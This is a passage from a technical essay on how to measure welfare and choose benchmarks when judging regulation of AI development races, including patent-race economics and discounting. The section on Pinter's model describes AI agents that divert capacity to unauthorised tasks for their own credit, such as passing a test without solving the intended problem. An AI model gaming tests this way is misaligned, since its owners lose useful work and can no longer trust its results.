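The result depends heavily on whether users keep their gains after a disaster. A medical discovery remains useful after the company that made it fails, but a service may disappear with its provider. If a disaster also wipes out users' gains, unsafe development gives users 1.5 times as much with probability 1 − p, almost the same gamble that developers face. The border then stays at 0.34 even with g = 20.

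*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) instead gives users who adopt safe AI a fixed benefit, and users who adopt unsafe AI that benefit multiplied by a factor of at most 1, which can be negative. Users therefore never gain more from unsafe AI than from safe AI, so counting them can only strengthen the case for safety. Adding a benefit of 20 points per developer per round to the running example, with a factor of 0.5 for unsafe AI, lowers the border to 0.21. With a factor of −1, safety is better at every level of risk. An evaluator who wants the result to depend on evidence should allow factors above 1, so that users can also benefit from faster products.

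### Models with users and regulators as players

Several evolutionary models give users choices. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) has three populations: users, who trust an AI system or stay away from it; creators, who build safe or unsafe systems; and regulators. Users who stay away get a payoff of zero. Creators build safe systems and users trust them only if regulators have an incentive to do their job. One solution is for users to base their trust on how effective the regulators are, which works as long as regulation is not too expensive.

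Other papers model different sets of actors. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers and so act as a soft form of regulation. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, and developers face a fixed institutional penalty for releasing unsafe systems, so regulators make no choices. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models regulators, AI companies and users to study misinformation, which is not a race but has a similar structure.

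These models predict behaviour better, since developers who lose users have a reason to change course. They also include a loss that the developers' average leaves out. If distrust keeps people from using a safe product, those people miss out on its benefits, but the developers' average includes only the lost sales.

Including users in the game doesn't settle how much weight they get. If two developers each gain 10.6 points from skipping safety work and a million users each lose 0.0001, the average developer gains far more than the average user loses, so welfare rises under a measure that gives the two populations equal weight. But the developers gain 21.2 in total and the users lose 100, so the sum of everyone's payoffs falls. To calculate that sum from average payoffs, the evaluator has to weight each population by its size, which an evolutionary model may not need for its predictions.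 Regulators' pay is also hard to count, because it may be a transfer from taxpayers.

### Industry profit, market welfare and outside losses

Tsoy distinguishes industry profit from market welfare. Industry profit is the combined profits of the model provider and the firms that buy access to the model. Access fees cancel out because the provider receives what the firms pay. Market welfare adds what consumers gain from their purchases after subtracting what they pay. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot, which may give customers wrong advice about cancelling a booking.

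Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data used for safety training. To see how the measures differ, take two agencies with moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and set the remaining parameters so that Tsoy's formulas give convenient numbers:

| Aim | Safety data per firm |
|---|---|
| Highest industry profit | 89 |
| What the firms choose | 103 |
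| Highest market welfare | 118 |
| Highest welfare after consumer harm, if training can remove the harm | 138 |
| Highest welfare after consumer harm, if training cannot remove it | 95 |

The firms invest more than is best for the industry, because a firm with fewer costly accidents takes sales from its rival, but less than is best for market welfare, because part of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices. A legal minimum of 118 would therefore reduce industry profit and raise market welfare. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.9), competition pushes investment above both levels, so a stricter minimum would no longer raise market welfare.

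The last two rows use an extension in which Tsoy subtracts the harm that accidents do to consumers, except for harm that company fines already cover, which would otherwise be counted twice. Including this harm can lower the best level of safety investment. Safer models reduce firms' costs, so firms sell more, and if each sale carries some harm that no training can remove, total harm grows. A tax on sales would be a better remedy for this remaining harm than less safety work.

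Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, counts losses to people outside the market. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attackers. It gives more capable systems broader access to its data and operations, so a breach of those systems does more damage. Social welfare is the firm's profit minus the expected breach losses of outsiders such as customers and partners, which Choi sets at e times the firm's own.

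| Industry | e | Deployment the firm chooses | Deployment best for welfare | Firm's profit at its own choice | Profit minus outside losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 2.49 |
| Industrial | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 1.96 | 0.47 |
| Financial services | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 1.69 | −1.22 |
| Healthcare | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | −2.50 |

The deployment levels come from Choi and assume a regulator who can limit deployment but leaves security spending to the firm. The last column follows from the model's formulas. A healthcare company makes a profit of 0.5 from its AI while outsiders lose 3, so the deployment counts as a gain when measured by profit, even though it leaves people worse off overall. Choi scales the firms' own losses to industry data on the cost of breaches, but presents the results as illustrations rather than estimates of actual deployment.

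Choi's welfare measure leaves out what customers gain. A hospital's AI might help patients by more than the 3 points that outsiders lose, but the recommendation of zero deployment doesn't account for this. Tsoy's market welfare includes customers' gains from their purchases but excludes harm from accidents. An evaluator of a race would need to count both customers' gains and accident harm.

### Other countries

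A national regulator may count only its own residents. Suppose two countries each have one developer, both developers are unsafe at p = 0.6, and one country considers a safety mandate that the other won't copy. The mandate would reduce the domestic developer's payoff from 30.8 to 0.6 and raise the foreign rival's from 30.8 to 60.96. That is a loss of 30.2 points measured nationally, but only 0.04 points across both countries, because the prize mostly moves from one country to the other.

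Harm to outsiders widens the gap between the two measures. The mandate prevents an expected loss of 0.6D. If half the victims of each disaster live in each country, the national evaluator counts 0.3D and approves the mandate only when D exceeds about 101, while an evaluator who counts everyone approves it once D exceeds 0.07. If both countries adopt the mandate, each developer earns 51 and the mandate raises welfare even by the national measures. A regime that fails a national test when one country adopts it alone may therefore pass when both adopt it by treaty.

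A government arguably owes its first duty to its own citizens, who fund it and vote for it. This may justify giving foreigners less weight, but it hardly justifies giving them none when a domestic company's accident injures them. The evaluator can report both national and global totals so readers can see where they differ. The question of whose welfare counts also arises for people not yet born, especially when a disaster could cause human extinction.

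### Sum and average

After deciding who counts, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their payoffs. The sum and the average give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed. The economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments for them in the 1950s. In the first, an impartial person ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. If that person maximizes expected utility, they will choose the society with the highest average utility. The second argument is a theorem. If every individual and the evaluator rank risky prospects by expected utility, and the evaluator is indifferent whenever all individuals are, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

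Suppose four people would receive 100, 0, 0 and 0 points under one regime, or 22 points each under another. The first regime has the higher sum (100 versus 88) and the higher average (25 versus 22), but many people would still prefer the second. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his argument is about utility, and these points are payoffs. If utility is the square root of payoff, so that an extra point means less to someone who already has many, average utility is 2.5 in the first regime and 4.69 in the second. An evaluator who simply adds up payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to everybody.

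The political philosopher John Rawls raised the deeper objection that a single person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but when one person loses so that another can gain, nobody receives both the loss and the gain. Harsanyi replied that an impartial choice has to weigh everyone's interests somehow, and that imagining an equal chance of being anyone prevents favouritism. Critics also doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. This is a real difficulty for adding up utilities, but any regulator who accepts a loss to one group to benefit another makes such a comparison, at least implicitly.

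The choice between the sum and the average matters when a regime changes the number of developers. In the short race, two safe developers earn 51 each, or 102 in total, while five earn 19.8 each, or 99 in total. A rule that shuts out three of the five therefore looks like a large success by the average, even though it saves only the cost of their safety work and the excluded firms lose their share of the prize. The evaluator can avoid this error by counting the same five firms under both regimes and giving those that stay out a payoff of zero.

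### Losers and compensation

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the running example at p = 0.6, a safety mandate is a Pareto improvement if only developers count, since each developer goes from 30.8 to 51. The test requires no comparison between people, and those affected have good reason to consent. But it can't rank most regimes, because nearly every real regulation hurts someone, and it lets a single loser block a change that would help millions. It also protects whoever does well under current arrangements, regardless of how they came to do so.

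Races often have such a person. Suppose one developer has a head start just large enough to win whenever both work at the same speed. Without regulation, both are unsafe. An agreement could make both work safely and divide the prize in various ways:

| Payoff per round at p = 0.6 | Leader | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 60.8 | 0.8 | 61.6 |
| Safe, equal shares of the prize | 51 | 51 | 102 |
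| Safe, leader gets 70 per cent | 71 | 31 | 102 |
| Safe, leader gets everything | 101 | 1 | 102 |

Equal shares raise the total by 40.4 points but leave the leader 9.8 points worse off, so the leader would refuse to sign. An equal split raises the total whenever p is above 0.34, but the leader gains from it only when p is above 0.66, so the conflict covers a wide range. A government can impose the agreement on a company within its borders, though the company may be able to move. When the competitors are countries, a treaty can't force the leader to take part.

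At p = 0.6, the leader objects to how the prize is divided, not to the safety work. Any agreement that gives it more than about 60 per cent of the prize leaves it better off than no regulation. But if the leader kept the whole prize, the rival would earn 1 point by keeping to the agreement and about 61 by secretly skipping safety work and overtaking the leader. A division such as 70 to 30 gives both a reason to join. Han and colleagues' review leaves open whether profit-sharing would reduce the pressure to race in practice.

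Economists developed a weaker test, the Kaldor-Hicks test, to avoid the veto. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Equal shares pass because the rival gains 50.2 points and could pay the leader 10. When payoffs are in money and people can transfer it freely, the test amounts to comparing total payoffs.

The test does not require the winners to compensate the losers, however. At p = 0.1 and D = 77, two unsafe developers each earn 18.3 points more than they would under a safety mandate, and outsiders expect to lose 7.7 points per developer. Each developer could give outsiders 7.7 points in advance and keep the other 10.6. But unsafe development passes the test even if the developers keep all 18.3 and outsiders bear the risk uncompensated. Tibor Scitovsky pointed out that the test can also be inconsistent, because when a change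 alters prices and incomes, both the change and its reversal can pass.

Defenders reply that adopting every policy with a positive total will make most people better off in the long run, since the losers from one policy win from another, and that taxes can correct the distribution. This argument is reasonable for ordinary regulations, of which there are thousands, but weaker for a race that happens once and ends with a single large prize. Tsoy's model also shows how compensation can fail even when everyone in an industry would benefit from it. The firms may be willing as a group to pay the provider for more safety work, but each negotiates its own access fee, so the payment is never made. Tsoy suggests a subsidy to the provider, which the regulator could partly fund by taxing the companies that benefit. When a regime needs the losers' cooperation, the evaluator should include the actual payments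 and check each participant's payoff, because a higher total will not persuade a reluctant leader to take part.

### Giving more weight to those who have less

Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure in 1970 that builds a dislike of inequality into the welfare figure. It gives the equal payoff that would be just as good as the unequal payoffs people actually receive:

((x₁^(1−a) + … + x_n^(1−a))/n)^(1/(1−a)),

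where x₁ to x_n are the payoffs and a is the aversion to inequality. At a = 0 the measure is the plain average. As a grows, it approaches the payoff of the worst-off person. (At a = 1 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place.)

With a = 0.5, the evaluator averages the square roots of the payoffs and squares the result. For payoffs of 100, 0, 0 and 0, the average root is 2.5 and the measure is 6.25. For payoffs of 22 each, the measure is 22. The first regime has the higher average payoff, but the second ranks higher on Atkinson's measure for any value of a above about 0.08.

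Nobody can observe a, but the evaluator can try several values and report where the ranking changes, as with the 0.08 above. Deciding what to put into the formula is harder. Suppose each of the four people already has 1,000 points from other sources. One regime then leaves them with 1,100, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, and the other leaves them with 1,022 each. With the same aversion of 0.5, the measure gives 1,024.6 and 1,022, so the unequal regime now ranks higher. Using people's whole wealth makes more sense, since someone who gets nothing from a race is not necessarily poor. It also helps with outsiders' losses, which on their own would be negative numbers that the formula cannot handle.

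The measure is poorly suited to companies, because a large company may belong to millions of people with modest savings and a small one to a billionaire. Equalizing payoffs between companies therefore may not reduce inequality between people. The evaluator would first have to trace profits and losses to owners, workers and customers, and the race models contain no information about them.

When payoffs are risky, the evaluator must also choose whether to measure inequality before or after the outcome is known. If all developers are unsafe, they have equal expected payoffs, so applying Atkinson's measure to those expectations leaves the border at p = 0.34. But if a disaster strikes one of two developers, that developer has nothing and the other has 77 points. With a = 0.5, this outcome is worth 19.25, half of the plain average. If the evaluator applies the measure to each possible outcome and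 then takes the expected value, unsafe development is worth 77(1 − p)(1 − p/2), and safety is better from p = 0.25 upwards. At p = 0.3, this evaluator would impose a safety mandate that the developers would reject based on their expected payoffs before the race.

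## Choosing the benchmark: no regulation, the planner's optimum and what a regulator can reach

A welfare figure means little without another to compare it with. Suppose developers in the running example earn an average of 45 points per round under some regime at p = 0.6. That is far more than the 30.8 they earn without regulation, but less than the 51 they would earn if everyone developed safely. It may or may not be the best a real regulator could have done.

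The comparison with no regulation shows what a regime gains. The comparison with the planner's optimum, which economists call the first-best outcome, shows how much welfare society still loses to the race. This planner knows everything and can tell every developer what to do. A regulator has limited information and a few tools, and the best result it can achieve with them is the second-best outcome. The regulator could have improved on any regime that falls short of the second-best outcome.

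If a national regulator's only tool is a safety mandate on its own country's developer, it should do nothing at p = 0.6, because the mandate would lower the two developers' average payoff from 30.8 to 30.78. The unregulated race is therefore already the second-best outcome, meaning the best this regulator can reach, even though it falls 20.2 points short of the planner's optimum. If a treaty let the regulator bind both developers, the second-best outcome would rise to 51, which equals the planner's optimum.

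The "no regulation" benchmark should be the outcome under the laws that would apply anyway, because a race without regulation usually still depends on some law. A patent race, for example, has a prize only because the state grants patents and courts enforce them.

### The price of anarchy

One can also express the gap to the planner's optimum as a ratio. The price of anarchy is welfare at the planner's optimum divided by welfare in the outcome that developers reach on their own. Computer scientists, who coined the term, usually divide by welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the running example, with always-safe and always-unsafe developers, this gives:

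| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's optimum | 61.6 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Worst equilibrium | 61.6 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| Price of anarchy | 1 | 1.66 | 2.21 | 6.62 |
| Same ratio with the outcome that imitation predicts | 1 | 1.66 | 2.21 | 1 |

The price of anarchy is highest at p = 0.9, even though imitation leads developers to safety there, so the ratio reflects a possible outcome rather than the likely one.

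The ratio also depends on where the welfare scale starts. If users gain 100 points per developer per round, whether or not developers are safe, the gap at p = 0.6 stays at 20.2, but the ratio falls from 1.66 to 1.15. If welfare without regulation is zero or negative, the ratio is not meaningful. A regulator needs the gap in points to judge whether a regime is worth its cost.

### Why patent races attract too much effort

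The Han race model fixes the number of developers, so it can't show whether a race attracts too many of them. Economists studied that question in the first models of patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) describes n identical firms that each make one investment, x, at the start. The investment gives the firm a success rate h(x), which is roughly its chance per year of completing the invention. The firm that finishes first gets the whole prize.

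Let P be the value of the prize on the day of the invention, r the interest rate, and a the combined success rate of a firm's rivals. The firm's expected payoff is

P × h/(a + h + r) − x.

Without r, the fraction would be the firm's chance of winning. Adding r reduces it to allow for the wait.

Loury finds that each firm invests more than would be best for the firms as a group. A firm that raises its success rate makes the invention arrive sooner, which is a real gain, but it also takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The firm counts both effects as its own gain, whereas a planner would subtract the rivals' loss.

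For example, suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, the interest rate is 0.1, and a success rate of h costs 500h². Each firm then invests 11.7, and their combined payoff is 51.9. If each invested 5.5 instead, their combined payoff would be 56.7, the highest they can reach together.

Loury finds that as the number of firms grows, each firm invests less, but the invention still arrives sooner on average. With five firms in the same example, each invests 7.1, and the average wait falls from 3.3 years to 1.7.

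Too many firms also join the race. If research spending has increasing returns at first, firms enter until expected profit falls to zero, and each ends up operating below its most efficient scale. If returns diminish from the start, expected profit stays positive however many firms there are, so entry never stops.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how firms pay, so that each firm pays a fixed cost F at the start and then x per year until someone makes the invention. The expected payoff becomes (Ph − x)/(a + h + r) − F. An extra rival now shortens the time for which a firm expects to pay, which makes intense research cheaper. Each firm therefore spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's finding. The conclusion that firms work below their efficient scale no longer holds either.

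Loury's two welfare conclusions hold under both kinds of cost. If a success rate of h costs 200h² per year in the two-firm example, each firm spends 7.1 per year, although 2.7 would be best for the pair. With five firms, each spends 10.1. So an evaluator can't tell from a rise or fall in effort per firm whether a race has become more wasteful.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, examine the speed of research, the number of laboratories and the risks they take. They find that competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that firms in a market may do research too fast and take too little risk. Risk here means uncertainty about whether and when a research project succeeds, not danger to the public. Firms may all rush into the reliable approach when it would be better for society if some tried a riskier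 one.

### When a race brings too little effort

These welfare results treat the winner's prize as everything society gains from the invention. Inventions usually bring benefits the winner can't capture. Customers may value a drug at more than its price, and other laboratories learn from the published research. Ignoring these benefits leads a firm to invest too little, the opposite of the overinvestment that results from ignoring its rivals' losses.

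A market can do too much research or too little. *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, by Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, compares a planned economy, a monopoly and competition for patents, using the example of natural resources. Monopoly makes technical progress slower than is efficient, while competition for patents can make it too fast, depending on how much of the resource there is. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, uses a different model, in which the amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms and the market does too little of it.

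### How many firms should enter?

Suppose each firm pays 5 to enter a patent race and then has a success rate of 0.1 per year. The prize is 100 and the interest rate is 0.1. By Loury's formula, each of n firms expects

100 × 0.1/(0.1n + 0.1) − 5 = 100/(n + 1) − 5.

Firms enter as long as their payoff is not negative, so free entry brings 19 of them. If the prize equals society's whole benefit, social welfare is the sum of the firms' payoffs. If society's benefit is 20 times the prize, social welfare with n firms is 2,000n/(n + 1) − 5n.

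| Firms | Average wait in years | Payoff per firm | Welfare if society's benefit equals the prize | Welfare if it is 20 times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 995 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 20 | 60 | 1,485 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15 | 60 | 1,580 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 5 | 45 | 1,755 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,805 |
| 24 | 0.4 | −1 | −24 | 1,800 |

If the prize equals the whole benefit, welfare peaks at 60 with three or four firms. Free entry reduces welfare to zero because 19 firms enter and together spend 95 to get an invention worth 95 after allowing for the wait.

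The waste arises because a firm that enters takes part of its expected winnings from its rivals. The fourth firm expects to win 20, but 15 of that comes from the other three, whose expected winnings fall from 25 to 20 each. The fourth firm adds only 5, by making the invention arrive sooner, and this is exactly what it costs to enter. In general, the nth firm adds one nth of what it expects to win, so the 19th firm, which expects to win 5, adds 0.26.

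If society's benefit is 20 times the prize, the 19th firm adds 5.26, slightly more than its cost, and a 20th would add 4.76, slightly less. Free entry then produces the right number of firms. The firms behave the same in both cases because they respond only to the prize, so we can't tell from their behavior whether there are too many. That depends on the ratio of society's benefit to the prize. Measured returns to research provide some evidence about this ratio. For a dangerous technology, it may be below 1. If society gains only half the prize, two firms are best, and free entry leads to a welfare of −47.5.

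A regulator with one simple tool can sometimes reach the planner's optimum. If the prize is the whole benefit, an entry fee of 15 raises the cost of joining to 20, and exactly four firms enter. Each firm's payoff is zero after the fee, but the government collects 60. Because the fee is a transfer, that revenue counts towards welfare, which is therefore 60, the planner's optimum. A fee of 5 would bring in nine firms and give a welfare of 45, closing three quarters of the gap between no regulation and the optimum.

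The regulator can set the right fee only if it knows what the invention is worth to society. If the benefit is actually 20 times the prize, the fee of 15 lowers welfare by 225, from 1,805 to 1,580. If the regulator considers both cases equally likely and has to choose one fee, its best choice is about 1.6, at which 14 firms enter the race.

| | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 902.5 |
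| Best single fee | 910 |
| Planner who knows the benefit | 932.5 |

The gap to the planner's optimum is 30 points, but the regulator can gain only 7.5 of them with the fee.

### Two developers who share the ruin

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the developer that deploys first pays I and, with probability π, gets the technology's value, V. Otherwise each developer loses D, even the one that waited. With I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.9, there are three thresholds for V:

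| Deploy when V exceeds | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the race | I/π | 1.11 |
| Threshold for a developer that counts its own loss | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 2.22 |
| Planner's threshold | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 3.33 |

The race threshold does not depend on D. The developer that deploys expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and its rival expects −(1 − π)D. Each developer compares deploying with letting the other deploy, and the expected loss from ruin cancels out because it is the same in both cases. If D rises from 10 to 100, the planner's threshold rises to 23.3 while the race threshold stays at 1.11.

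At V = 1.11 each developer expects to lose 1 point, although both would get zero if neither deployed. An evaluator who used 2.22, the value at which a developer breaks even, as the no-regulation benchmark would therefore make the race look safer than it is in this model. Overconfidence makes the race worse. A developer that believes its own deployment is 90 per cent safe and its rival's only 80 per cent would deploy at any positive value.

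The planner's threshold is a lower limit because it marks the point at which deploying now is better than never deploying. In the model, more time for safety research makes deployment safer, so a planner who could wait might choose to deploy later. The planner also counts only the two developers' welfare. If ruin caused everyone else a further loss of 80 points, the threshold would be 12.2.

The paper describes two ways to raise the race threshold to the planner's threshold of 3.33. The first is to give the rival a third of the technology's value, which makes deploying first less attractive. The share must be larger when D is larger relative to I. The second is to impose a liability of 2D, here 20 points, on a developer whose deployment goes badly. The paper concedes that no company or state could set aside twice the cost of global ruin. A liability of 10 would raise the threshold only to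 2.22.

The required sum depends on when the developer pays. The paper's formula charges the developer only if the deployment goes badly, but its text describes a deposit that the developer forfeits whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. Under the rule in the text, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, only 2 points, would raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 3.33, because the developer would be certain to lose it. If certificates are reliable, the second-best outcome could then be much closer to the planner's optimum than the figure of 2D suggests.

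### Ideal planners and imperfect markets

The planner in the shared-ruin model knows V, D and π, decides for both developers, and enforces the decision at no cost. Every real market falls short of such a planner, so a gap between them is no argument for any particular regulation. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called arguing for regulation from such a gap the "nirvana approach". The choice is between a flawed market and a flawed regulator, and this approach compares only the market with the ideal.

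A regulator's mistakes can do more harm than the race does. Suppose a regulator grants permits to deploy in the shared-ruin model and believes that the chance of safe deployment is 50 per cent, when it is really 90 per cent. It would then refuse permission until the technology's value, V, reached 22. The two developers lose 15 points if the regulator blocks a technology worth 20, but only 2 points if they deploy at the race threshold. The comparison depends on D, the size of the ruin. If D were 1,000, deployment at the race threshold would lose them 200 points. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the losses from both kinds of error, because neither can be worked out from the planner's optimum alone. Enforcement also costs money, which the ideal planner never has to spend.

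Moving part of the way towards the planner's optimum may not help either. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one obstacle to the optimum has to stay, removing another can leave people worse off. The one-sided mandate above is an example, because it makes one developer do what the planner would want but still lowers average welfare.

The first-best benchmark is still useful as an upper limit on the gain from regulation. In the running example at p = 0.6, a regime that costs more than 20.2 points per developer per round cannot be worthwhile if welfare includes only developers' payoffs. The limit is zero in the innovation zone.

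### A planner with the same limits as the market

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) avoids the nirvana approach by using a planner who controls no more than the firms do. It models a market of many small firms rather than a race for one prize. Firms buy computing capacity and let AI agents run it. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it credit, such as passing a test without solving the problem its owner intended. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a shared loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

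Owners know that their agents do this but can't stop them. The planner can't stop them either, and can change only how much capacity firms install. Social welfare is people's expected utility from consumption and doesn't include the agents' credit.

Each firm ignores what happens when all firms expand together. More capacity increases the demand for workers and raises wages. Useful AI work needs human workers, so higher wages make it less profitable, and agents divert more capacity. The greater diversion makes a common loss more likely. This risk threatens the firms' income but not the agents' credit, so the agents divert still more and production falls. People also face a greater risk of losing what the economy produces.

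Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in capacity raises human welfare under these conditions:

- The economy has one sector, and firms hire workers after the agents have divided up the capacity.
- The agents divert some capacity.
- Firms have installed the amount that competition leads them to choose.
- The feedback from risk is limited. When one more unit of diversion makes a common loss likelier, agents respond by diverting less than one further unit.

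If the feedback exceeds one unit, a small increase in capacity raises welfare instead. The hiring condition matters less, because if firms hire first, the wage effect disappears but the two effects of risk remain, so a small cut still raises welfare.

In Pinter's numerical example, competition leads firms to install 1 unit of capacity. At that level, adding a little more capacity means giving up 0.200 in utility per unit for a social benefit of 0.141. Welfare is highest at 0.86 units, so the example supports a 14 per cent cut in capacity rather than a halt. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration. When Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, their central answers implied fairly little diversion and little feedback from risk, though such answers are weak evidence.

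The recommendation to cut capacity follows from the planner's inability to prevent diversion. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, they would choose the same capacity as the planner, and no cut would be needed. An ideal planner would therefore forbid diversion, but a regulator who cannot prevent it cannot use that advice.

Even with these limits built in, the right policy depends on which tools the regulator has. Pinter extends the model to two sectors whose products complement each other, such as software and consumer devices. More capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which can draw the other sector's agents back to useful work. In the paper's example, agents in one sector divert 61 per cent of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25 per cent.

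| Small charge on capacity | Change in welfare per unit of charge |
|---|---|
| Only the sector with high diversion | +0.029 |
| Only the sector with low diversion | −0.007 |
| Both sectors | +0.022 |

A regulator who can't tell the sectors apart would do best to charge both. This common charge raised welfare in all 27 variants Pinter tried with different weights on the agents' credit.

Closer checking of the agents is another possible tool. If all firms check their agents more, useful production grows and wages rise, which removes some of the benefit. Pinter finds that extra checking at unchanged capacity may raise or lower welfare, while moving a little money from capacity to checking raises it.

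The second-best benchmark also has a weakness, because it depends on what the evaluator assumes the regulator can do. If the evaluator rules out every tool, the existing market is the best achievable outcome. It is therefore worth recalculating welfare with each limit removed. For the regulator who governed only one developer, a treaty would add 20.2 points per developer per round. In the patent race with an unknown benefit, the best single fee gains 7.5 points, and learning the benefit before setting the fee would add another 22.5. That regulator should be willing to spend more on researching the benefit than on running the fee.

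## Choosing how to count time

A regime and its benchmark can only be compared over the same period. The welfare figures for the Han race model so far have been points per round, averaged over a race. But in the running example, developers need 100 rounds if they do the safety work and about 67 if they skip it, so the two totals are divided by different numbers. In the short race, where the prize makes up nearly all of the payoff, the innovation zone exists only because of this difference in the number of rounds used to calculate the averages.

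### One race in three units

Over a whole race, two safe developers each get B/2 and two unsafe ones each expect (1 − p)B/2. Han and colleagues divide the first amount by W rounds and the second by W/s. This multiplies the unsafe developers' prize by s and puts the border at p = 1 − 1/s, or 0.33.

The averaging follows a convention for repeated games, in which a player's success is its mean payoff over all rounds. In a race, averaging can change which behaviour scores highest, because the number of rounds depends on what the players do. In most repeated games the number of rounds doesn't depend on their behaviour, so averaging leaves the ranking unchanged.

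We derived the following results ourselves. If we count welfare per race and ignore the small round payoffs, safety is better when B/2 > (1 − p)B/2, which is true at any positive p, so the innovation zone disappears. If we include the round payoffs, safe developers earn 5,100 points per race and unsafe ones earn 5,133(1 − p), so safety is better when p is above 0.0065. At p = 0.2, a safety mandate lowers welfare from 61.6 to 51 points per round but raises it from 4,107 to 5,100 points per race.

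The third option is to discount, which means giving a gain less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of r per round, a prize that arrives after t rounds is worth e^(−rt) times its face value. Safe developers wait W rounds for it and unsafe ones W/s, so safety is better when

p > 1 − e^(−rW(1 − 1/s)).

The exponent contains the number of rounds that skipping safety work saves, W(1 − 1/s), which is 33 in the running example.

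| How the evaluator counts time | Safety is better above p =, if s = 1.5 | Safety is better above p =, if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Per race | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted at 0.1% per round | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Discounted at 1% per round | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Discounted at 1.2% per round | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Per round | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The table leaves out the round payoffs, which move the borders in the s = 1.5 column by less than one percentage point. A discount rate of about 1.2 per cent matches the per-round measure at s = 1.5 but not at s = 3, so the average cannot be justified as discounting at a fixed rate.

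The match also depends on a known finishing date. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, make the length of the race random: after each round there is a fixed chance that developers need another. They keep the same averaged payoffs and the same zones. If skipping safety work multiplies the chance of finishing in any round by s, we find that safety is better under discounting when

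p > rW(1 − 1/s)/(1 + rW).

At 1 per cent per round, the border is then 0.17 instead of 0.28. The border never rises above 1 − 1/s, however high the discount rate. In a race of random length, an infinitely impatient evaluator would use the per-round border.

The evaluator's choice of time unit doesn't change what developers do. If developers copy whoever earns most per round, as the model assumes, they choose safety above p = 0.78. A per-race evaluator would see a dilemma at almost every risk below that. If developers instead compare whole races, as they might, s doesn't affect their comparison either, and they choose safety above p = 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The evaluator needs to choose the welfare unit separately from establishing how developers compare payoffs, which is a question of fact.

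### Which unit fits which race

Averaging per round is right when a new race of the same kind starts as soon as the last one ends. In 600 rounds, safe developers complete six races and unsafe ones complete nine. At p = 0.2, each unsafe developer expects to keep its half of the prize in 7.2 of those nine, against six for a safe developer, so speed pays. This assumes that a disaster costs a developer one race and leaves the next untouched. If disasters hit both developers together and the first one ends the series, each expects only 3.5 half-prizes, and safety is better. (Extinction is the extreme case of a disaster that ends the series.)

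The average also suits steady income, such as the market earnings that dominate the long race. At p = 0.4 with a million steps to go, safe developers earn 1 point per round and unsafe ones 1.2. Safe developers have the higher total per race, 1,000,000 points against 800,000, only because the unsafe developers' race ends a third sooner and the count stops when it ends. If the unsafe developers' sales continue at the same rate afterwards, they are still ahead.

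Welfare should be counted per race when the prize can be won only once. The first patent on a particular drug is one such prize. Another is supremacy in some field of AI, which the Han race model was built for. Han and colleagues note that the model treats even long-term targets such as artificial general intelligence as reached in a single race, though they doubt that one race would be enough. If it were enough, the per-round average would favour faster development for leaving time for another race, even though there would be no second prize to win.

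Discounting suits a single prize that is worth more if it comes sooner. It is also the safest choice for a mixed case, because the evaluator can weight every gain and loss by its date, including those after the race. A discount rate of zero weights all dates equally.

### The social discount rate

The social discount rate is the rate at which a society, as opposed to a company or an investor, reduces the weight of later gains. Governments state it per year, so applying it to the model requires deciding how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a month, the safe race takes 8.3 years and the unsafe one takes 5.6, so skipping safety work brings the prize forward by about 2.8 years.

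Many governments start from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg.

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which is how much less weight we give someone's well-being merely because it comes later. The second term reflects growth, since an extra pound will mean less to people if they are richer in future. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. When μ is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra pound.

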